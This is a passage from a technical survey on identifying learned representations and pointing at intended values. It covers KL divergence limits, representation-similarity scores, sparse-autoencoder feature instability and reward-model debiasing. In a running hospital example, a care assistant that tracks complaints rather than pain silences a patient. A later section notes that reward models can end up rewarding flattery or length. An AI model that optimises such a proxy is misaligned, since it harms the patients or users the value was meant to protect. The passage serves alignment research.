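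So the difference between natural latents can't be bounded by a multiple of the KL divergence between the agents' distributions. But 50 bits is small only compared with a million. A single message sent down the line would almost certainly show which agent was right, at odds of about $2^{50}$ to 1. One reader points out that agents with slightly different training data wouldn't normally disagree like this. Another doubts that concepts should always be stable under small updates, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists describe a whole system.

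The post and later work propose several ways around the problem:

- **Use another measure of distance.** Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different, so a better measure might not call them close. The drawback is that KL divergence connects the theory to information theory and thermodynamics.
- **Require natural latents to survive updates.** *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* considers a weighted mixture of models. If a latent stays approximately natural however we change the weights, it is approximately natural in each model separately.
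- **Assume one true distribution.** Both agents would then look for latents that are natural over the actual environment, as far as they can tell.
- **Use a resampled latent.** This consists of a fresh draw of each observable given the others. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values this latent is likely to have, but they agree to within about 100 bits about what each value implies for the messages. A general bound exists for such latents, but it becomes weaker as the number of observables grows.
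- **Start from shared data instead of shared probabilities.** *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines a customer and a bartender who agree on which drinks count as "one of those". Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that consider every computable explanation and favour short ones. In this version of the theory, the lengths of computer programs replace probabilities.

One reader suggests that the distance between two distributions should take interventions into account, and this is the most relevant suggestion for a system that acts. People use abstractions to control the world as well as to predict it, so two distributions should count as close only if they lead to similar actions. A nurse and an assistant could agree almost perfectly about ordinary days on the ward and still disagree about what the muscle relaxant does. A distance based on interventions would count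 that disagreement in full.

### Close predictions, different representations

Identifiability theorems have the same weakness, because most of them assume that two models make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study what happens when the predictions are only close. They consider models that choose among a fixed set of labels, such as image classifiers and language models, which choose the next word or part of a word. The model represents each input $x$ by a vector $f(x)$ and each label $y$ by a vector $g(y)$, and gives the label a probability of

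$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors vary in every direction of the space, then their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, so $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with the same matrix $A$ for every $x$.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this doesn't extend to models whose KL divergence is merely small. If there are more labels than dimensions, then for any positive divergence, however small, there are two models at least that close whose representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data and still represent the inputs differently.

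KL divergence gives almost no weight to improbable labels. Suppose two models each give a patient a probability of 0.9998 of being in severe pain. The first gives moderate pain 0.00019 and no pain 0.00001, while the second has these two numbers the other way round. The divergence between the models is less than 0.001 bits, but their probabilities for moderate pain differ by a factor of 19, as do their probabilities for no pain. The position of $f(x)$ depends on the logarithms of such probabilities, so it can differ a great deal between the two models.

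The proof constructs a second model from the first by rearranging which label has which vector and moving the representations of the inputs along with their labels. As the label vectors get longer, both models assign more probability to the same answers, but their representations stay where they are. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear correlation between the representations, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at or below 0.001. Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Two of their image classifiers had nearly equal losses but placed trucks next to different categories.

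Closeness does carry over under a different distance, the log-likelihood variance distance. It puts the logarithms of the models' probabilities on a common scale and measures how much the differences between them vary across inputs and across labels, counting improbable labels as much as probable ones. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, so it reflected a difference between the models that the KL divergence did not.

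If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

$$d_{\mathrm{SVD}} \le 2M\epsilon$$

where $d_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ measures the mismatch between the representations after a linear transformation of each, with 0 for a perfect match. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The label vectors and input vectors must span the whole space, even when the comparison leaves out one label.
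- The relative probabilities of the labels must vary between inputs.
- Certain covariance matrices of the transformed representations must be invertible.

The bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

This distance gives weight to improbable labels again, but the guarantee for $f(x)$ still averages over the inputs in the data. If only one patient in a thousand has received the muscle relaxant, two models can represent such patients quite differently and still be close on average. A hospital that plans to let its assistant prescribe the drug would have to compare the models on those patients separately.

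## Measuring and removing the ambiguity that remains

A theorem's guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail in a particular network, so it is worth measuring how the learned latents relate to the intended ones. In a simulation, we can compare them directly because we know the true latents. For trained networks, researchers usually compare separate training runs or collect labels from people.

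### One measure for each kind of ambiguity

To check a guarantee, we need a score that ignores the transformations the theorem leaves open and falls when the latents differ in any other way. For permutation and scaling, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for causal representation learning, defines it by pairing each true latent $Z_i$ with a different learned coordinate. We choose the pairing $\pi$ that makes the correlations as strong as possible, then average their absolute values:

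$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(Z_i, \hat{Z}_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

If we correlate ranks instead of values, applying an increasing or decreasing function to any coordinate also leaves the score unchanged, so it suits latents recovered only up to elementwise reparametrization.

For affine maps, we fit a linear regression that predicts the true latents from the learned ones and report $R^2$, the share of their variance that it explains. For rotations, we can use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one representation with how similar the same pair is in the other. In its linear form, with one row per input in the matrices $X$ and $Y$ and every column centred on zero,

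$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating a representation, or multiplying all of it by one number, doesn't change the score.

For arbitrary bijections of latents with finitely many values, the right measure is conditional entropy, which should be zero in both directions.

The table shows the first three scores for several pairs that a model might learn in place of pain $p$ and complaints $c$, when $p$ and $c$ are independent and standard normal.

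| Learned in place of $(p, c)$ | MCC | $R^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-3c,\ 2p)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| $(p^3,\ c^3)$ | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $(0.6p + 0.8c,\ -0.8p + 0.6c)$ | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2p + c + 5,\ p - c)$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $(p, c)$ turned about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance from it | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In every row, the learned pair determines $p$ and $c$ exactly, so a measure of lost information would show no loss. When the MCC is computed with ranks, it rises to 1 in the second row.

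The third row is the dangerous one because its $R^2$ and CKA are both perfect, yet its first coordinate is the mixture that led the care assistant to silence a patient. Joshi and colleagues point out that $R^2$ can't distinguish an affine mixture from a permutation. Even the MCC of 0.80 may look reassuring to someone who doesn't know that rotating two independent latents can never lower the MCC below 0.71.

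Comparing several scores therefore helps. If the latents determine each other but $R^2$ is low, the relation between them is nonlinear. If $R^2$ is 1 but the MCC is lower, the coordinates are linear mixtures.

### Scores that mislead

The scores in the table are easy to interpret because pain and complaints are independent there. A model that has learned $(2p + c,\ p + 2c)$ has an MCC of 0.89 if pain and complaints are independent, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. Joshi and colleagues tested the common measures on hand-constructed representations and found that correlated latents raised the MCC of mixed representations to as much as 0.97.

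*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) describes a related weakness of $R^2$ when latents cause one another. Suppose pain and complaints have a correlation of 0.9, and a model has learned pain but nothing else about complaints. Pain alone explains $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in complaints, so the average $R^2$ across the two latents is about 0.9, and a reader could easily conclude that the model has recovered both.

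Chance can also produce a high MCC. With $m$ learned coordinates and $n$ labelled cases, the best match to a given latent among completely unrelated coordinates has a correlation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

For 16,384 coordinates and 100 labelled patients, that is about 0.44. The hospital could reduce it to 0.14 by labelling 1,000 patients, or it could test the match on patients it didn't use to choose the coordinate.

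A system may also score highly even though it no longer works. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) corrupted language models and then restored their internal representations until each layer had a CKA of about 0.99 with the original. The restored models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times that of the original, and they almost never agreed with it about the most likely next word. When Han trained the models to match the original's outputs instead, perplexity came within about 1% of the original's and agreement reached 98%, although the internal representations were no better aligned.

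Han's explanation is that later layers read particular coordinates. If we rotate a representation by $Q$ and leave the next layer's weights alone, that layer gets the wrong inputs, but CKA doesn't change. The gap between 0.99 and 1 may matter too, since a small difference can fall in a direction later layers rely on. A pointer also reads particular coordinates, so a hospital that checked its retrained assistant only with CKA could miss that coordinate 1 no longer represents pain.

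### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders give the clearest evidence of how much coordinates vary in practice. Researchers train them on a language model's activations, hoping that each learned feature will correspond to a single concept. The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers must match the features of two autoencoders before comparing them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the random starting point. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching between the two autoencoders' features, once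 using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a clear explanation doesn't show that a feature will reappear with another seed. Longer training increased the overlap between autoencoders, while adding features reduced it.

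Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training objective. The autoencoders may therefore not fit the data equally well, in which case they don't strictly belong to one equivalence class. But someone who points at a feature faces the same practical problem either way.

A follow-up study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the variation is a choice of axes within a shared region. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either in almost every run or in almost none.

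The unstable features rarely matched one by one, but together they occupied much the same directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with known features, where the autoencoders recovered the region that the features spanned but not the individual features. A pointer to the whole region could therefore still work after retraining when a pointer to one feature would not.

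They also found that removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction of activations or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable features, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. These results are reassuring for explaining a model's typical behaviour, but less so for pointing at values, because a rare concept can matter a great deal to a patient and still have little effect on the average prediction.

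### Concepts in next-word predictors

There is a theoretical reason to expect linear maps in particular. As in the models that Nielsen and colleagues study, the probability of a next word $y$ after a context $x$ depends on $f(x)^\top g(y)$. Suppose that "groaned" appears only in notes about patients in pain and "smiled" only in notes about patients who aren't. Then the probability of "groaned" is the probability of pain given the context, multiplied by the probability of the word given pain. Doing the same for "smiled" and taking the logarithm of the ratio gives

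$$f(x)^\top\big(g(\text{groaned}) - g(\text{smiled})\big) = \log\frac{P(\text{pain} \mid x)}{P(\text{no pain} \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The left-hand side is a linear function of $f(x)$, so a perfect predictor must represent the log-odds of pain linearly, even though nobody trained it to estimate pain.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, generalize this to many discrete concepts. They argue that if different next words carry varied enough information about the concepts, $f(x)$ is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of every combination of the concepts' values. They report results that fit this relation in simulations and in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

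The theorem needs roughly one dimension for each combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts would need about a million dimensions. It is also less reliable when words are only weak evidence of a concept. Liu and colleagues include an error term for this case and expect it to vanish as the context and the next word come closer to determining the concept, but it doesn't always. Suppose a nurse writes "restless" about 90% of patients in pain and 20% of the rest, and otherwise writes "calm". As the probability of pain rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, its log-odds double from 4.6 to 9.2. The probability of "restless" rises only from 0.893 to 0.900, so its log-odds barely change, from 2.12 to 2.20. Training a model only to predict the word therefore does little to make it represent the difference in the probability of pain.

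### Several explanations for one network

Some researchers look for the algorithm a network implements instead of individual features. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed this function perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

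They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 different ways. These counts exclude trivial differences such as swapping 0 and 1.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This resembles adding environments in identifiability theory, since an interpretation has to fit every task. These networks are much smaller than language models, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over. But they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

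The number of explanations also depends on how freely we may redescribe the network's internal states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies a test called an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, replace the part of its internal state that supposedly holds some variable with the value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the variable may not correspond to any single neuron, we may first pass the internal state through an invertible alignment map.

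Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task will pass this test perfectly on any network that solves the task if the alignment map is unrestricted. The main condition is that every layer has a different internal state for every input. Each state then determines which input produced it, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from the state and put it in whichever coordinate we plan to replace.

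Their experiments show that such maps can be found in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to name Juana as the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With flexible nonlinear maps, the algorithm passed almost every test even on untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on fully trained models.

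The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In another task, even nonlinear maps scored only about 50% for one algorithm. The theorem is still a strong reason to choose the class of permitted maps before looking at the scores, and to run the same test on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as well, the score probably comes from the alignment map rather than from anything the trained network learned.

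### The price of labels

People can remove some of the remaining ambiguity by telling the system what the true latents are in a few cases. How many cases they need depends on which transformations are left.

Suppose a theorem recovers 20 yes-or-no latents up to swaps and flips, and each label gives the true values of all 20 in one state. After $k$ labels, every true latent has a column of $k$ zeros and ones, and so does every learned coordinate. Each learned coordinate's column is either the same as the column of the true latent it recovers or the exact opposite. We can therefore match every coordinate to its latent if no two true latents have columns that are the same or opposite.

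There are $2^k$ possible columns, which form $2^{k-1}$ pairs of opposites, and each latent needs a pair of its own:

$$2^{k-1} \ge 20$$

Five labels give only 16 pairs, so at least two latents would share a pair, and we couldn't tell them apart. Six labels give 32, which is enough. To choose the six states, we number the latents from 0 to 19 and write each number with five binary digits. In the first state, every latent is 0. In the second, every latent takes the value of its first digit, in the third, its second digit, and so on. The first label shows which learned coordinates are flipped, and the other five give the number of the latent behind each coordinate.

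If the hospital can't choose the states, it needs more labels. When all the latents are independent fair bits, a given pair has the same or opposite columns across $k$ random labels with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. With 15 labels, the chance that at least one of the 190 pairs remains ambiguous is at most $190/2^{14}$, or about 1.2%.

Now suppose the learned code is related to the true state by an arbitrary bijection. Twenty bits have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states, and a label matches one code to one state but implies nothing about the others. As long as two codes remain unmatched, we could exchange them without contradicting any label. Only when a single code is left can we match it by elimination, so we need

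$$2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$$

labels. It hardly helps to ask only about pain, even if we know that exactly half of the states involve pain. In the worst case, the last two codes are one with pain and one without, and we still need to label one of them.

The table adds some cases with 20 real-valued latents. It assumes error-free labels and states that don't happen to line up in special ways.

| What remains open | Labels needed |
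|---|---|
| Swaps and flips of 20 yes-or-no latents | 6 |
| Permutation and scaling | 2 |
| Permutation, scaling and a shift in each coordinate | 3 |
| Affine maps | 21 |
| Permutation and arbitrary curved functions of each coordinate | No finite number |
| Arbitrary bijection of the states of 20 yes-or-no latents | 1,048,575 |

An affine map between 20-dimensional latents has 400 mixing weights and 20 shifts. Each label provides 20 equations, so we need 21 labels to get 420 equations. If a recovered coordinate differs from the true one only by a scale and a shift, a straight line relates them. We can draw a line through any two points, so we need a third label to find out which coordinate fits. If a curved function relates them, it can bend between the labelled points, and we can limit the error only by assuming that the function is increasing or smooth.

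Additional structure can reduce the number of labels needed to resolve even an arbitrary bijection. If all the states have different known probabilities, as in the earlier example with four states, we can match codes to states by how often they occur, without any labels. But telling apart a million states this way would take an enormous amount of data.

Real labels contain errors. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) match human concepts to latents that are known up to a permutation and elementwise functions. They predict each concept from all the learned coordinates at once, with a penalty that favours using only one, and then choose the matching of concepts to coordinates with the strongest coefficients overall. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels, so halving it takes four times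 as many labels. The bound depends on the number of coordinates only through the logarithm of that number.

The guarantee also requires features of different coordinates to have correlations below 1/14, or about 0.07. The correlation between pain and complaints on a real ward would almost certainly be higher. Fokkema and colleagues found that their method still worked well in tests on representations that didn't separate the latents completely. But if two coordinates are perfectly correlated, no amount of data can determine which one the label refers to.

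### When a value and its proxy always agree

Suppose the hospital labels 1,000 patient-days, and patients complain on exactly the days they are in pain. The columns for pain and complaints are then identical, so a pointer to either coordinate fits all 1,000 labels. Another 1,000 labels of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

The six-label scheme avoids this by including unusual states. To tell two yes-or-no latents apart when either may be flipped, we need at least one labelled state where they agree and one where they differ. For pain and complaints, a single silent patient in pain could provide the state where they differ.

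Such patients may be hard to find by chance. If pain and complaints differ on one day in 1,000, the hospital must label about 3,000 random days to have a 95% chance of including at least one such day. It would do better to look for these patients deliberately, for example among those who can't speak. Whoever labels the days also has to know about the pain. If nurses judge pain by complaints, they will mislabel exactly those patients, and the labels will confirm the wrong pointer.

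An intervention can create cases that ordinary data lack, such as patients who still complain about the food after a painkiller has removed their pain. Joshi and colleagues' position paper on interpretability describes the same problem with sentiment and topic in a language model. If every available change to the text affects both, a method with an identifiability guarantee will recover some combination of them but neither one separately. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

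If changing one of the assistant's internal coordinates changes its behaviour, we learn that the assistant uses that coordinate, but not whether the coordinate represents pain or complaints. To find that out, we have to change the patient's pain and see whether the coordinate changes too.

When experiments are impossible, observing varied settings can sometimes replace them. Suppose that on one ward in ten, complaints don't match pain, for instance because the patients are very stoical. If we pick wards at random, we need 29 to have at least a 95% chance of including one such ward, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$.

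*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind of question. It extends a standard framework in learning theory from how many examples a learner needs to do well on new ones to how many imperfect objectives, or proxies, it must see to do well on the rest of the family. Each proxy has its own data, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. The resulting guarantees depend on how the family represents the intended goal and on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner has seen with those it hasn't. If every proxy uses complaints to stand in for pain, seeing more proxies doesn't help.

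### Extracting concepts with a guarantee

Another approach is to change the feature-finding method's assumptions until the features are unique. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) extend Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem about intersecting sets of maps so that it covers models in which concepts produce activations with some randomness. They then use the theorem to work out when sparse features are unique.

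Let the activations be $z = Gc$, where $c$ lists the strengths of the concepts and each column of the matrix $G$ is the direction of one concept. There are more concepts than dimensions, but at most $s$ of them are active at a time. The spark of $G$ is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero. Squires and Ravikumar show that if

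$$\mathrm{spark}(G) > 2s$$

then the model recovers the concepts up to relabelling and scaling.

Two different lists with at most $s$ active concepts each can differ in at most $2s$ places. If both produced the same activations, their difference would give a combination of at most $2s$ columns that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, and that pain points along $(1, 0)$, fear along $(0, 1)$ and distress along $(1, 1)$. Any two of these directions are linearly independent, but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. The condition holds if only one concept can be active at a time, since $3 > 2$, but fails if two can be active, since $3 < 4$. The activation $(1, 1)$ could then mean distress alone, or pain and fear together.

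Ordinary sparse autoencoders encourage sparsity but don't enforce the condition on the spark, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking for uniqueness after training, but a large autoencoder has too many sets of columns to test one by one. With 64 active features out of 16,384, for example, the condition applies to every set of up to 128 columns.

The theorem also assumes that any combination of up to $s$ concepts can occur, with their strengths varying freely. If pain and complaints are always active together in fixed proportion, one feature can represent both, and nothing in the method favors separating them. So methods that rely on sparsity also need varied data.

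Some methods obtain the variation by filtering the data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start with a general dataset, then select further datasets by a noisy reading of some concept, such as pictures of dark red objects. They assume that each concept is linear in some representation of the data, but the function from that representation to the observations may be highly nonlinear. Under mild conditions on the datasets, $n + 2$ of them are enough to identify $n$ concepts up to order, scale and shift, so 22 datasets would be enough for 20 concepts, however many other latents the data contain.

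The method needs so few datasets because it doesn't try to recover those other latents. Rajendran and colleagues note that earlier theorems typically required about as many environments as the whole latent space has dimensions. Selecting data is also easier than intervening, since the hospital only has to sort its existing records. But the selection determines what the method finds. If the staff choose days of "severe pain" by counting complaints, the method may recover complaints rather than pain, and its guarantee would still hold.

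Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, also identify concepts by comparing different classes of observations, but they don't assume that concepts are linear or that the generative model has a particular form. When the classes aren't varied enough to identify every concept, their theory still gives guarantees for some concepts through local comparisons. That suits the hospital, which needs to identify pain but may not need the model to separate the colour of the curtains from the time of day.

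### Removing proxies from reward models

Developers often train a language model by having people compare pairs of responses, fitting a reward model that predicts their choices, and then training the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a pointer to what people want, but it can easily end up rewarding a proxy such as length or flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses identifiability theory to remove proxies before fitting the reward.

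Ng and colleagues assume that two groups of latents produce each prompt and response. One group depends on a known label $S$ for the unwanted feature, such as response length, and the other is independent of $S$. Suppose the text determines all the latents, and the probability of any event involving the unwanted group changes with $S$. Then a learned block whose distribution is the same for every value of $S$ can't depend on the unwanted group. They prove that a model that fits the whole distribution recovers the independent group up to an invertible map, and that two values of $S$ can be enough.

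The map may mix the coordinates within the block, but this does no harm because the developers fit the reward model to the recovered block afterwards.

In simulations, Ng and colleagues measured recovery with a nonlinear regression in each direction, which suits this kind of guarantee, and obtained an average $R^2$ of 0.83. They then tested the method on two sets of text:

- In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers during training, which tempted the reward model to favour agreement over accuracy.
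- In the second, which used shoe reviews, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

They varied these associations in the test data and recorded each model's accuracy in the worst case.

| Reward model | Agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Earlier method that penalizes dependence on the proxy | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
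| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model did worse than chance on the shoe reviews because it kept relying on colour and size after the association had reversed. The new method's accuracy was modest, but on the agreement test it stayed within 0.05 of a model trained on data without the misleading phrase, so most of the method's errors on that test have a cause other than the phrase.

For the shoe reviews, they also trained reward models on other parts of the learned representation. Worst-case accuracy was 0.53 with the unwanted block alone and 0.55 with both blocks. Adding the unwanted block to the good one made the reward model worse, even though it had more information.

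The good block includes only latents that are independent of $S$, so it can exclude the value the designers want to keep. On the ward, a designer who wanted to stop the assistant from rewarding silence might set $S$ to the number of complaints. But pain causes complaints, so it isn't independent of $S$ and would end up in the block to be thrown away. The method is safest when the proxy has no real connection with the value, or when the designers can collect data in which they have broken that connection.

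Ng and colleagues also prove a result for cases where nobody has labelled the proxy. They assume that several people judge the same responses, and that each person's reward is a linear function of some of the latents. If the judgments vary enough, a learner can recover the block of latents that everyone uses. For example, if one nurse's ratings depend on pain and complaints, and another's depend on pain and how often the family visits, the shared block is pain.

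This block matches the intended value only if every judge considers every component of the value and no proxy influences every judge. If every nurse gives some weight to complaints, complaints stay in the shared block, and hiring more nurses with the same habit won't remove them. If one nurse ignores a kind of suffering, the method can't recover it, because it isn't common to all the nurses' judgments.
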